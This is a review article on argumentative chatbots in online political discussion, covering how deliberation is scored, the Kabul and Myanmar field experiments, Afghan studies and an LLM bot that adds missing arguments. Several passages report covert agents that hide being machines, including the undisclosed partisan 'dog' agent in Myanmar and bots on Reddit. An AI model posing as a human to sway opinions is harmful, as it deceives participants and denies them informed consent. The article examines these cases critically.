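# Argumentative conversational agents in online political discussion: whether they can improve deliberation and what could go wrong

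## What argumentative agents are and how deliberation is measured

An argumentative agent is a dialogue system that takes part in a discussion by offering arguments or counter-arguments, or by asking others for them. Such systems have been used in a city consultation, group chats, practice debates and political threads on social media. Many are built in the hope of improving deliberation, which is discussion where people give reasons, weigh those of others and may revise their views. The worries are manipulation, bias and the gradual replacement of human participants.

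In an invented thread on a town's online forum, Ruth writes that the council should close Market Street to cars on Saturdays, because children could then walk to the library safely. Owen replies, "Leave it open. This is a daft idea from people who don't think." An agent could intervene here in at least six ways.

| Role | What the agent might write | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Add an argument | "Nobody has mentioned the bus, which would need another route." | A bot in a group chat; Grok on X |
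| Oppose a speaker | To Ruth: "The cars would move to School Lane, where more children walk." | An attacking agent in Myanmar; practice debates; persuasion experiments; covert bots on Reddit |
| Rephrase a message | To Owen, before he posts: "I'd keep it open. I don't think this plan is ready." | Rephrasing assistants |
| Ask a question | To Owen: "What do you expect would happen if the street closed?" | A facilitating agent in Kabul; chatbots that prepare people for a discussion |
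| Draft a joint statement | "We could try four Saturdays and count the shops' takings." | Mediators |
| Speak for someone absent | "Mrs Hale is at her till. She would accept a closure if vans could deliver until ten." | Delegates |

The roles of argumentative agents differ in how much of the talking the machine takes over. A rephrasing assistant changes a person's words but not their opinion, while a delegate takes part in the discussion in the person's place. One system can fill several roles, and in any of them it can be a covert agent, which hides its purpose or the fact that it is a machine.

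### From stored arguments to prompted models

The simplest agents follow rules. A classifier, a model trained on labelled examples, sorts each new post into a category such as proposal or objection, and a rule picks the reply. For example, if a proposal has drawn no objection, the agent posts the stored question "What could go wrong with this?" More complex versions draw on a collection of arguments, sometimes stored as an argument graph that links each argument to those it supports or attacks. *Machine Learning for Enhancing Deliberation in Online Political Discussions and Participatory Processes* (Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) lists 36 tasks that software could do for political discussions, from translation to spotting duplicate posts. Researchers first treated many of these as classification problems and now try generative models on them.

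A large language model (LLM) learns from large amounts of text to generate text in reply to a prompt. Its developers write instructions for it and no longer write the replies themselves. *ARGSBASE* (Turkstra, Nabhani and Al-Khatib, 2026) describes a system in which one person deliberates with two LLM "deliberators", which are prompted to make claims, justify them and answer criticism. A third model moderates, and a fourth keeps a running list of agreements and open questions. Much of the work went into writing the prompts. One model kept referring to the examples in its instructions, so the developers deleted the examples. Another handled long instructions badly, so they gave it short ones. The moderating model could not follow all the turn-taking rules, so they moved some of them, such as the ban on speaking twice in a row, back into ordinary program code.

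All twelve people who tried the system agreed that it helped them consider several perspectives. That is encouraging for a prototype, but a questionnaire without a comparison group cannot show that anyone reasoned better. Operators also lose some control when they move to LLMs. They can read everything an agent with stored arguments will ever post before it runs, whereas with an LLM they can read only the instructions in advance and have to check the output as it comes.

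### Deliberation and persuasion

Researchers usually measure opinion change by asking people for their position on a scale before and after a discussion and taking the difference. Deliberation depends on the quality of the discussion itself, which Behrendt and colleagues sum up as rationality (people exchange arguments), interactivity (they listen and respond), equality (all have the same chance to take part) and civility. Opinion change alone therefore doesn't show whether people deliberated. Owen might come to support the closure because eleven neighbours posted the same slogan, or he and Ruth might trade good reasons for an hour, understand each other much better, and both vote as they would have voted anyway.

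Experiments show that better deliberation does not always come with more opinion change. *Small Differences that Matter* (Baccaro, Bächtiger and Deville, 2014) compared three procedures for group discussions in Geneva about the political rights of foreigners. Opinions changed most when participants did not have to take a position at the start, but under that procedure they showed no learning, deliberated poorly and were most influenced by the group. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), groups whose members had first talked to a reflective chatbot deliberated better than the other groups, but their opinions did not change any more than theirs.

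Gerber, Bächtiger and colleagues (2014), in *Deliberative and non-deliberative persuasion*, use the term deliberative persuasion for opinion change that follows from statements backed by reasons. In *The Argumentative Theory* (2016), a review of the evidence, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier reports that better arguments on the whole produce more opinion change in deliberating groups, though in some cases repetition mattered more than quality. Comparing opinions before and after a discussion does not show which of the two changed them. Evidence that an agent changes opinions therefore shows only that it has influence, and evidence that it improves deliberation has to come from the discussion itself.

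### The Discourse Quality Index

Researchers usually examine the discussion with the Discourse Quality Index (DQI). *Measuring Political Deliberation* (Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2003) introduced the index for parliamentary debates and based its standards on the discourse ethics of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In his account, a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could accept its consequences, and people find out whether they can by giving and criticising reasons. A coder reads a debate speech by speech, skips whatever contains no demand (a proposal about what should or should not happen), and scores the rest in seven categories.

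Suppose a third neighbour, Priya, also answers Ruth: "Leave it open. The shops earn most of their money on Saturdays from people who drive in, so a closure would cost them sales they can't make up. Ruth is right about the children, though. Could we close it until noon? That would be best for the town as a whole."

| Category | Codes | Owen | Priya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | 0 interrupted; 1 normal | 1 | 1 |
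| Level of justification | 0 no reason; 1 a reason without a link to the demand; 2 one complete inference; 3 two or more | 0 | 2 |
| Content of justification | 0 group interests; 1 neutral; 2a greatest good of the greatest number; 2b help for the least advantaged | 1 | 0 and 2a |
| Respect toward groups | 0 only negative remarks; 1 neither negative nor positive; 2 at least one positive | 1 | 1 |
| Respect toward demands | same codes | 0 | 1 |
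| Respect toward counterarguments | 0 ignored; 1 acknowledged but degraded; 2 acknowledged neutrally; 3 valued | 0 | 3 |
| Constructive politics | 0 holds position; 1 compromise that belongs to another agenda; 2 compromise on this one | 0 | 2 |

Owen gets a 0 on counterarguments because he never mentions the children. He would have got a 1 if he had mentioned them and sneered. Priya gets a 2 for justification because she gives one complete chain of reasoning, from closure to fewer drivers to lost sales. A coder could argue for a 2 on her respect toward Ruth's demand. In the content category, Owen gets a 1 for mentioning nobody's interests, which is oddly higher than the 0 he would get for a plea on behalf of the shopkeepers alone. Priya has two codes in that category because its codes can overlap.

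Steenbergen and colleagues calculated a single score by adding the scores for level of justification and respect toward groups, plus one point for any appeal to the common good. Owen scores 1 and Priya scores 4. In their test case, a House of Commons debate on women's issues in February 1998, the 56 relevant speeches ranged from 1 to 6, with a median of 4, the same as Priya's score.

Two of the index's creators coded that debate independently and agreed on 461 of 504 judgements, or 91.5%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and runs from 0 at chance level to 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.62 for level of justification and 0.56 for respect toward counterarguments. These are decent figures for trained coders who had designed the scheme. It is less certain that the categories measure one underlying quality. In the nine speeches where all five varying categories applied, respect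 toward demands went down as the others went up. The researchers suspected that the adversarial British system was the cause, but nine speeches are too few to confirm this.

The index also leaves things out, most of which its creators list. It does not measure sincerity, because a coder cannot see whether speakers mean what they say. It also does not measure humour, tone of voice or the absence of people who never got to take part. Nor does it assess the substance of arguments, so two complete inferences from false premises score a 3. Bächtiger, Gerber and Fournier-Tombs (2022) add that it takes too little account of context and a discussion's purpose. The index also has no pass mark. Bächtiger and Lindell quote the political theorist John Dryzek's verdict that "the index is just a comparative measure", so a higher score means that one group deliberated better than another, not necessarily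 that it deliberated well.

For argumentative agents, the most serious gaps are those over sincerity and substance. An LLM instructed to justify every claim, praise the other side's point and offer a compromise will score well whatever its operator wants and whether or not its facts are right. An agent that writes a third of the messages in a thread can also raise the average score without any change in how people write, so only the humans' messages can show whether people deliberated better.

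### When a language model does the scoring

Hand-coding is slow, so researchers increasingly have an LLM apply the codebook. Li and colleagues adapted the DQI to online chat, replacing participation with a code for whether a message engages with what others wrote, and had an LLM score 10,486 messages three times each. The model's scores were consistent across the three rounds. Three human raters also scored each of 108 messages for comparison. The correlation between the human consensus and the model, where 1 would be a perfect match, was 0.70 on the total score, 0.74 on level of justification, and 0.05 on respect toward groups.

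The last number makes agreement look worse than it was, since the model and humans gave the same code to 73% of messages. Nearly all messages get the same code in that category, and with so little variation the correlation can be low even when most codes match. Still, the low number means that the scores are barely useful for distinguishing more respectful messages from less respectful ones. The model's total score is also imprecise for single messages, falling within one point of the human total for fewer than half of them. Averages over whole discussions are more reliable, provided that the model's errors do not favour one side of the comparison.

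Scores are less reliable when LLMs also write the debates. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), three LLMs scored 630 turns of debates that one of them, GPT-6-sol, had generated. On level of justification, the other two judges agreed with GPT-6-sol barely more than chance, with kappas of 0.11 and 0.08. Two human annotators also differed widely, averaging 1.36 and 2.39 on the scale from 0 to 3. One likely reason is that LLM prose follows the norms of good discussion so uniformly that raters have few differences to detect. In *Evaluating AI Dialogue with the Discourse Quality Index*, Okuhara and Ito (2025) ran sixty discussions among LLMs with facilitators of ten different personalities, and the average scores all fell between 8.20 and 8.50.

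*From DQI to C-DQI* (2026) proposes testing a codebook by checking whether different models agree, arguing that models are diverse while human annotators often share a background. Agreement is a reasonable check against the quirks of a single model, but it is weaker evidence that the scores are right, since models that learned from similar text can make the same mistake. The paper therefore also proposes comparing the scores with other indicators of discussion quality.

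### How to read the experiments

If people choose whether to talk to a chatbot, the curious and open-minded may choose it more often, and their discussions might have gone better even without it. Random assignment addresses this by letting chance decide who gets the agent. The two sets of people then differ beforehand only by chance, and statistics can estimate how large those differences are likely to be. When people talk in groups, each group counts as one observation because its members influence one another. The 1,173 participants in Li and colleagues' study, who talked in groups of three, therefore make 391 observations.

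The analysis can also produce significant results by chance. Comparing seven DQI categories across three conditions takes 21 tests, and at the usual 5% threshold about one of them will look significant even if the agent has no effect. In a preregistered experiment, the researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before they see the data, so readers can distinguish the planned test from one that happened to give a significant result.

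Studies use different scales, but a standardised effect size such as Cohen's d puts their results on a common one. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual scores. If discussions score 5.0 on average without an agent and 5.3 with one, and the standard deviation is 1, then d = 0.3.

One way to picture this is the common-language effect size, which *Common-language effect sizes* (Vanhove, 2016) defines as the probability that a random score from one distribution exceeds a random score from the other. For bell-shaped distributions of equal spread, the gap between the two scores averages d and has a spread of √2, so the probability is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. For d = 0.3, that is Φ(0.21), or about 58%, compared with 50% for a treatment that has no effect. In the handout *CL*'s example of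 American men's and women's heights, d is about 2 and a random man is taller than a random woman 92% of the time.

Other conversions sound more impressive. Li and colleagues converted their d of 0.31 into the statement that 61.8% of the treated groups scored above the median control group. That figure compares the treated groups with a fixed midpoint, while the 58% compares two random draws. The value of d also depends on whether the gain is divided by the spread across groups or across individuals. Group averages vary less, so the same gain of 0.23 DQI points in that experiment gives a d of 0.31 across groups and 0.22 across individuals.

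### Why an artificial opponent might help

The main theoretical reason to expect any benefit from an artificial opponent comes from *Why do humans reason?* (Mercier and Sperber, 2011), which argues that reasoning evolved chiefly for producing arguments to convince others and for evaluating the arguments others produce. On this account, people who argue for their own view are biased, because arguments for the other side would not help them convince anyone. They are also lazy, as Mercier puts it, because waiting for an objection takes less effort than foreseeing all of them. They are more demanding when they judge other people's arguments, and objective enough to accept a strong one. Reasoning should therefore work badly in solitude and well in an exchange between people who disagree.

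The favourite evidence that people reason better in groups is the Wason selection task. Participants see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and must say which to turn over to test a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". The answer is the vowel and the odd number. About 10% of people get it right alone, compared with about 80% in experiments where people worked in groups. Mercier and Sperber argue that the others don't simply defer to the cleverest member, citing transcripts in which most people give up their first answer only after someone has thoroughly convinced them that it was wrong.

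The theory also predicts when discussion will do harm. When everyone in a group already agrees, members offer arguments for the shared view that nobody challenges, and they come to hold it more strongly. Reading a hostile argument with no chance to reply can have a similar effect, because the reader thinks of rebuttals that nobody answers. An agent could in principle help in both situations, by introducing disagreement to the group and by answering the reader's rebuttals. Mercier also cites studies in which students who had argued a great deal with others later wrote more balanced essays on their own. An agent used as a practice opponent would aim for the same effect.

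It is unclear how far this carries over to politics. Mercier and Sperber concede that group work across all kinds of tasks has had very mixed results. The card task has a provable answer, so whoever finds it can win the others over, but nobody can prove that Market Street should close. Mercier replies that discussion has also improved forecasts, medical diagnoses and opinions about policy, where proof is rarely available. But he says the participants must share some incentive, even if it is only the wish to hold accurate beliefs. An agent whose operator wants a particular answer does not meet this condition, however good its arguments are.

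## A facilitating agent in Kabul and an attacking agent in Myanmar

In early 2020, the city government of Kabul asked residents online how the city should pursue the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. An argumentative agent joined halfway through the discussion. *Argumentative Conversational Agents for Online Discussions* (Hadfi, Haqbeen and colleagues, 2021) describes this early field use and a small student debate about policy in Myanmar, where the agent praised one side and attacked the other. Neither experiment used LLMs. Programmers wrote the agent's rules and stock sentences, so readers can trace how a post led to a reply.

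### From a post to a reply

The agent ran on D-Agree, a discussion platform that the computer scientist Takayuki Ito and his colleagues developed in Japan. The city of Nagoya had used the platform in late 2018 to collect ideas for its long-term plan, and 157 people registered and posted 432 opinions (Ito, Hadfi and Suzuki, *An Agent that Facilitates Crowd Discussion*, 2021).

D-Agree organises a discussion with the Issue-Based Information System (IBIS), a scheme that Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel published in 1970 for ill-defined problems with many stakeholders. An issue is a question that needs an answer, an idea is a possible answer, and pros and cons are arguments for and against an idea. For example, someone might raise the issue of how Nagoya could solve its congestion, and someone else might suggest the idea of a traffic tax. If that idea has attracted few pros, the agent asks what its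 merits are.

The software checked for new posts every minute and waited for four of them before it replied. It arranged the posts as a tree. A neural network then read each sentence word by word in both directions, estimated the probability of each of the four labels, and chose the most probable one. Haqbeen (2022), in *A Study on Conversational AI Platform for Participatory Democracy*, reports the probabilities for a question about how to make neighbourhood functions work well in Kabul's gozars, the city's traditional districts: 99.3% for "issue", 0.6% for "con" and almost zero for the other two.

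Most sentences are harder to label than that one. Ito and colleagues report an F-score above 0.80 for issues, where 1 means the software found every issue and labeled nothing else as an issue. Their human annotators agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.66.

Next, the software turned the labelled tree into an argument graph ⟨A, R⁻, R⁺⟩, where A is a finite set of arguments, R⁻ is the set of attacks, which come from the cons, and R⁺ is the set of supports, which come from the pros. The agent then evaluated the graph to find which arguments held up and where the discussion needed another argument.

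### Which arguments hold up

Hadfi and colleagues used admissibility as one of the tests in this evaluation. The test comes from a 1995 paper by the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung and depends only on which arguments attack which, not on their content. A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks itself or another member. A set defends an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, some member of the set attacks the attacker. A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.

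Suppose the thread about Market Street contains three arguments:

- a: The council should close the street on Saturdays, because children could then walk to the library safely.
- b: A closure would cost the shops sales, because their Saturday customers drive in.
- c: Those customers could use the car park behind the shops, so they would still come.

Here b attacks a, and c attacks b. Three arguments can form eight sets.

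| Set | Conflict-free? | Defends its members? | Admissible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty set | Yes | Yes, it has none to defend | Yes |
| {a} | Yes | No, it has no answer to b | No |
| {b} | Yes | No, it has no answer to c | No |
| {c} | Yes | Yes, nothing attacks c | Yes |
| {a, c} | Yes | Yes, c answers b | Yes |
| {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, b, c} | No | | No |

The largest admissible set is {a, c}, so the case for closing the street holds up, but only because of the car park. Before anyone mentioned the car park, {b} would have been admissible and {a} would not. An agent could use this to detect that Ruth's proposal had an unanswered objection and ask the others whether they had a reply. Hadfi and colleagues describe this kind of prompt, in which the agent asks one participant to support or attack another's argument.

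The test is limited because an unanswered argument is always acceptable, so c survives even if there is no car park. Dung's definition also does not cover supports, and Hadfi and colleagues do not explain how the agent weighed them.

After the evaluation, the agent picked a stock sentence and filled in names and phrases from the thread. Ito and colleagues wrote about 200 rules for this in D-Agree after consulting professional facilitators. In the sample messages from the two experiments, the agent thanked people, asked for more or expressed doubt in general terms, but made no arguments about city planning, taxes or trade. The software analysed arguments in some detail but relied on people to make them.

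### Kabul: more ideas and faster posting

The municipality invited residents through its Facebook page and website. Of the 1,076 people who registered, 76 (7%) were women. The discussion ran from 20 January to 18 March in two phases of equal length, and the agent took part only in the second. The researchers kept it out of the first phase so that people could start the discussion among themselves and the agent could learn from their posts.

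Hadfi and colleagues write in the abstract that the agent increased the number of ideas and issues. In the results section, however, ideas and pros increased after the agent joined, while issues and cons were more numerous in the phase without it. The conclusion contains both versions. The results section is the better guide because it describes the counts directly. It is also the only version that fits the researchers' interpretation that the discussion turned from raising problems to finding solutions.

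They also report that "responsiveness time" fell from 2,017 seconds without the agent to 381 seconds with it, or from about 34 minutes to just over 6. For a day with n messages posted at times t₁ to tₙ, they define it as the average gap between one message and the next:

r = [(t₂ − t₁) + (t₃ − t₂) + … + (tₙ − tₙ₋₁)] / (n − 1) = (tₙ − t₁) / (n − 1)

The times in the middle cancel out, so the figure depends only on the number of messages and the time between the first and last. Three messages at 9:00, 9:10 and 10:00 give 30 minutes, even if none is a reply to another. The figure measures pace, and people in a faster thread may or may not be responding to each other. Hadfi and colleagues do not explain how they combined the daily averages into one number per phase. A few quiet days could have raised the first number considerably, and they mention one such day, the sixth.

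Even if the pace did increase fivefold, a before-and-after comparison cannot show that the agent caused it. People who discuss a shared problem often begin with complaints and get to proposals later, so the shift from issues to ideas might have happened without the agent. The agent's "consensus policy" was built on a similar progression, taking a discussion from opening remarks through mediation to a conclusion. By the second month participants also knew the platform better, and those who had lost interest had probably stopped posting. The second phase also overlapped with the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, which may have given people more time online or other things to worry about.

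Running parallel threads and randomly assigning the agent to half of them from the start would have dealt with most of this, because both halves would have gone through the same weeks and stages of discussion. Later tests of moderator bots used random assignment.

The counts are also weak evidence of deliberative quality. Fewer cons could mean that people had settled their objections, or that an agent which kept asking for merits had discouraged them from raising any. The most useful post in the Market Street thread, Priya's, was mostly an objection.

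The municipality found the platform useful. Haqbeen reports that between September 2019 and August 2021 it ran 306 discussions on D-Agree, in which more than 15,000 people posted over 71,000 opinions. He also credits the joint experiments with the city's decision to let residents elect their wakils, the neighbourhood representatives it had previously appointed. That would be an important result, but any consultation that reached enough residents might have achieved it, even without an agent.

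### Myanmar: sixteen students and a partisan agent

In the second experiment, sixteen computer science graduate students spent a day on each of two questions: whether they agreed with recent taxation as a way to improve education in Myanmar, and whether Myanmar should promote globalisation. They wrote under nicknames such as "seahorse" and "kiwi". The agent was "dog", and the researchers didn't reveal that it was a program until the end. This covert use of an agent raised the same problem of consent that later caused a scandal over bots on Reddit's ChangeMyView forum.

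Eleven of the students already knew something about the issues, and five did not. When one of the eleven posted a message, the agent replied with praise if the message agreed with the main stance of the debate and attacked if it disagreed. With the other five, the agent stayed neutral and posted only facilitating messages.

In Hadfi and colleagues' example of an attack, the agent asks the writer of a post, by name, to "provide something more constructive". In a debate on closing Market Street, Owen would have got this reply and perhaps deserved it, but Priya would have got it too, because the rule depended on the writer's side and not on the quality of the post. The attacks were not counter-arguments, and the theory that an opponent improves people's reasoning assumes that the opponent gives reasons, so the experiment hardly tested it.

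The students stated whether they agreed or disagreed before and after each debate. The paper gives the results as percentages, which look larger than the numbers of students they represent.

| Students | Messages from the agent | Changed their minds on taxation | Changed their minds on globalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 with prior knowledge | Praise or attack | 1 (9%) | 0 |
| 5 without | Neutral | 2 (40%) | 1 (20%) |

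Hadfi and colleagues conclude that the agent "polarised the debate by reinforcing the initial stances". For that to be true, the informed students would have had to end up further apart or more convinced than they began. The survey recorded only agreement or disagreement, so it could not detect whether students who kept the same position had become more certain of it.

The one informed student who switched, seahorse, is also a poor fit for the claim. Seahorse moved from disagreeing with the tax to agreeing with it, the side the agent praised. If the agent influenced seahorse, it did so by persuasion, but something another student wrote could just as well have caused the switch.

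The comparison between the two groups cannot support the claim either, because they differed in both what they knew and what messages they received. The informed students got praise and attacks, while the uninformed ones got neutral messages. People who know little about a question may change their minds more easily whatever a chatbot writes to them, and this alone could explain the result. To test this, the researchers would have had to give both kinds of message to both groups.

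Chance could also explain the result. Suppose three of the sixteen students were going to change their position on taxation regardless of the agent and of what they knew. Of the 560 ways to pick three students from sixteen, 120 include at least two from the group of five, so a result at least this lopsided would occur 21% of the time.

Hadfi had already reported what appears to be the same experiment in *A Study on the Polarisation Effects of Biased Conversational Agents* (2020). Despite the title, its abstract reports only that informed debaters kept their positions and uninformed ones changed theirs. The 2021 paper compares this with a 2018 experiment by Christopher Bail and colleagues, in which Republicans who followed a liberal Twitter bot became substantially more conservative. But those Republicans moved away from the bot's views, whereas ten of the eleven informed students in Myanmar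 kept their positions on both questions. The debate shows that a crude partisan agent changed few minds, if any.

### Women's contributions after the fall of Kabul

The Taliban takeover in August 2021 ended the municipality's use of D-Agree and became the topic of a better-designed experiment. For *Conversational agents enhance women's contribution in online debates* (2023), Hadfi, Okuhara and colleagues recruited 240 Afghans aged 20 to 30 and paid each $12.50 for a two-hour discussion in English about how the country had reached that point and what would happen next. The participants talked in groups of four, some all female, some all male and some mixed, and the researchers randomly assigned which groups had the agent. They again did not disclose beforehand that it was a machine.

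The clearest effect was in the all-female groups, which posted more ideas with the agent than without it (p < 0.0001). They also used a more varied vocabulary (p < 0.01). Men in all-male groups also wrote more varied posts when the agent was there (p < 0.05).

Many of the other reported comparisons are between groups that differed in two ways. For example, women in all-female groups with the agent raised more issues than women in mixed groups without it (p < 0.01), which could be due to the agent, the absence of men or both. Hadfi and colleagues think inhibition played a part, because in Afghanistan a woman who raises problems or objections in front of men may seem to be challenging her expected role.

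If the aim is for women to take part on equal terms, an agent has to help in mixed groups. The researchers biased the agent in these groups to react more positively to women's posts. Women there tended to exchange more messages with other participants, but the paper reports no significant increase in their issues, ideas or arguments compared with mixed groups that had no agent. They also offered fewer pros and cons than women in women-only groups with the agent. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) sums up earlier research as showing that agents can "significantly enhance women's participation" in online debates. This experiment supports that conclusion for women-only discussions.

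Comparing four kinds of group in pairs, on four IBIS categories and for each sex, makes 48 possible tests, so some of the weaker results may be due to chance. The result for women's ideas is strong enough to remain credible despite the number of tests. The number of discussions of each type is also unclear. Groups of four would make 60 discussions in all, so an even split would leave only ten per condition.

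The participants were also far from typical. The researchers selected them for education, English and experience with social networks, in a country where, by the researchers' figures, 23% of women can read. As in Kabul, they counted contributions but did not assess their quality, so women may have said more without the discussion getting better.

### Later work from the same group

In the group's next randomised experiment, the researchers told participants about the agent in advance, and it appeared as "AI facilitator". Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues (2024), in *E-contact facilitated by conversational agents reduces interethnic prejudice and anxiety in Afghanistan*, put 128 people in groups of four, each with two Pashtuns and two Tajiks or Hazaras. The groups spent two hours on a proposal for Afghanistan's frozen assets and then three days on one for informal settlements. Twenty-four groups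 had the agent and eight did not.

In the three-day discussion, participants with the agent contributed an average of 26.3 ideas each, compared with 19.8 without it (d = 0.43, p = 0.039), and wrote about 1,900 words instead of 1,500 (d = 0.44, p = 0.034). Both differences are significant, but the analysis treats the 128 people, rather than the 32 groups, as its observations, which probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Whether the agent asked mainly for issues, mainly for ideas or for everything had no detectable effect on prejudice or anxiety.

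The main finding is about prejudice, which Sahab and colleagues measured on a scale from 1 (would marry a member of the other ethnic group) to 7 (would exclude members of that group from the country).

| | Before | After both discussions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the agent | 3.04 | 2.78 | −0.26 |
| Without the agent | 2.50 | 3.00 | +0.50 |

The two changes differ by 0.76 points, but 0.54 of that was there at the start, because the people about to meet the agent happened to be more prejudiced. At the end the two sets of participants were only 0.22 points apart, a d of about 0.15. People who score unusually high or low on one occasion tend to score closer to the average on the next, so some of the movement might have happened anyway. Anxiety about meeting the other group shows a similar pattern, falling from 1.34 to 1.17 with the agent and staying at 1.20 without it. The researchers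 did not preregister the study, because they were unsure whether they could carry it out under the Taliban.

All these experiments measured how much people wrote or how they felt about each other. Hadfi and Ito (2022), in *Augmented Democratic Deliberation*, proposed a way for agents to measure deliberation itself and then increase it. Their idea is that people deliberate when influence runs in loops. If Ruth makes a proposal, Priya objects, and Ruth comes back to the objection, the exchange forms a loop, whereas Owen's remark leads nowhere. The proposed score is

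Δ(G, T) = Σ I(C₁; …; Cₙ | T, Θ)

where G is the graph of the discussion, T is the topic, Θ is the set of IBIS types and the sum runs over all loops. C₁ to Cₙ are the texts of the messages in a loop, and I is their mutual information, roughly how much one can infer about some of the messages from the others. The agent would add its own posts wherever they raised the score most, in order to bring important points back to people's attention.

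Hadfi and Ito did not test the proposal, and the score probably would not pick out good discussions. Two neighbours who kept repeating the same slogans to each other would produce many loops with very similar content. Hadfi and Ito recognise part of this problem, noting that loops can also mean an endless argument or an echo chamber, and they want to find the conditions under which opinions settle. They also warn that most research on deliberation uses Western standards, so an agent built on it may not suit other cultures. Their other concerns are misinformation, polarisation and whether people should entrust deliberation to machines at all.

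The group has continued to test its facilitator in Afghanistan. *Conversational AI as a Facilitator Improves Participant Engagement and Problem-Solving* (Sahab et al., 2024) extended the work to five cities. The group has also begun to replace the older technology. *An Automated Multi-Phase Facilitation Agent Based on LLM* (Dong, Ding and Ito) presents a facilitator that uses an LLM to guide a discussion through several phases.

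## A bot that adds missing arguments to a group chat

The agent in Kabul could ask residents for objections but could not raise any itself. ArgumentBot follows a group chat, looks for arguments that nobody has made, and posts one of them. Valeria Vuk, Cristina Sarasua and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich present it in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*. They tested it on 4,397 people in two preregistered experiments.

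### Two forerunners

In a randomised field experiment published in 2017, an "artificial facilitator" took part in an online forum about a political initiative. Participants arranged their arguments in a tree based on IBIS, the scheme that the Kabul agent also used. The facilitator, whose designers drew on Mercier and Sperber's argumentative theory, followed rules to ask people why they disagreed with an argument, or whether a strong counter-argument had made them ready to revise their opinion. It increased interaction among participants but only partly increased what they learned.

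Kim, Eun and colleagues (2021), in *Moderator Chatbot for Deliberative Discussion*, tested DebateBot, a rule-based moderator in the messaging app Telegram, on 64 people in 12 groups. The groups discussed two ethical dilemmas, one about self-driving cars and one about an AI that seems to be conscious. In half the groups, the bot picked out people who had written little and asked them by name what they thought. People replied to 54 of its 59 requests, and members of these groups contributed more evenly. The evidence is thin because each of the four conditions had only three groups, and none of the questionnaire results was significant when the researchers compared groups instead of individuals. They also warn that DebateBot may not suit divisive political topics.

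Everyone in one of the groups agreed from the start, and the group never considered the other side. DebateBot could not prevent this because it could only draw out opinions that members already had.

### How ArgumentBot finds a missing argument

ArgumentBot uses a list of arguments that its developers wrote in advance for one question, whether healthcare should use AI. They sent open questions to 66 experts from politics, academia and civil society across Europe. Two of the researchers then coded the answers into 38 arguments, each with a one-sentence explanation. The list includes benefits such as faster diagnosis and lower costs, and risks such as job losses and threats to privacy.

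Discussions last ten minutes. After two, five and eight minutes, the software sends an LLM the chat log and the list, and the LLM carries out three instructions:

1. List the arguments that people have mentioned.
2. List those that nobody has mentioned since the start.
3. Pick one of the missing arguments at random, put it into the sentence "Have you considered [argument]?" and add the explanation.

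One group was discussing whether better data would make AI less biased when the bot posted "Have you considered reliability?" and said that human limitations do not affect AI's performance. The bot does not tailor its arguments to the current discussion or ask anyone to respond.

### The two experiments

Vuk and colleagues recruited British participants through Prolific, a website for paid research, put them in groups of four or five, and randomly assigned each group to a condition. Control groups had no bot. In the first experiment, in July 2024, the bot appeared either as "Alex", which implied an ordinary participant, or as "Alex (Moderator)". The second experiment, in December 2024, added "Alex (AI Participant)" and "Alex (AI Moderator)".

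The main outcome was how many different arguments from the list each person mentioned. The table's last two columns give effects per person in standard deviations relative to the control group, and an asterisk marks p < 0.05.

| Experiment and label | Different arguments per group | Gain | Arguments per person | Felt representativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no bot | 14.7 | | | |
| 1: Alex | 16.2 | 1.5 | 0.16* | −0.06 |
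| 1: Alex (Moderator) | 16.2 | 1.5 | 0.33* | −0.11 |
| 2: no bot | 15.4 | | | |
| 2: Alex | 16.2 | 0.8 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| 2: Alex (Moderator) | 17.4 | 2.0 | 0.23* | −0.19* |
| 2: Alex (AI Participant) | 16.4 | 1.0 | 0.06 | −0.15* |
| 2: Alex (AI Moderator) | 16.6 | 1.2 | 0.15* | −0.19* |

The moderator result is solid because it appears in both experiments and barely changes in a model that allows for group members influencing one another. With a gain of 2.0 arguments and a spread of a little over 3, a random group with the moderator would mention more arguments than a random control group about two times in three.

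The result for the bot as an ordinary participant is weaker, because the effect per person disappeared in the second experiment. Groups with this bot still averaged 0.8 more arguments than the control groups, but that difference could be due to chance, since its standard error is about 0.4 with roughly 105 groups per condition.

### Does repeating the bot's argument count?

The bot posts three arguments per discussion, and groups gain between 0.8 and 2.0 arguments. That gain could include repetition, because a participant who repeats one of the bot's arguments raises the count. The researchers removed the bot's comments and had GPT-4o, an LLM, compare each remaining comment with the list of arguments, which still included the bot's three. For example, if someone replies that reliability matters because computers don't get tired, that counts as an argument gained.

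The whole effect could therefore come from group members repeating the bot's arguments. If a group repeats two of the bot's three arguments and would have thought of neither, it gains 2.0 without its members coming up with any new arguments themselves.

The groups would probably have to take up slightly more than that, since some of the bot's arguments would have come up anyway. Control groups in the second experiment mentioned 15.4 of the 38 arguments. If they did so at a steady pace and every argument was equally likely to come up, about 0.7 of the bot's three would have appeared without it. To gain 2.0 by repetition alone, groups would have to take up 2.7 of the three. The true figure is probably lower, because the arguments still missing after several minutes tend to be ones people rarely think of.

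The other possibility is that the bot gives people new ideas. Vuk and colleagues print an exchange in which the bot mentioned AI's ability to spot rare symptoms. One participant answered that AI would have much larger databases, and another asked whether nurses would lose their jobs, neither of which the bot had brought up. In a second exchange, the bot mentioned that AI is difficult to fit into existing healthcare systems, but people kept talking about efficiency and jobs.

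The chat logs could help separate the two explanations. The researchers could recount the arguments without those the bot posted. For a fair comparison, they would have to run the software on the control groups' logs, let it pick three missing arguments at the same minutes, and leave those out of the control groups' counts. If the groups with the bot still raised more arguments, the bot would have prompted arguments beyond its own.

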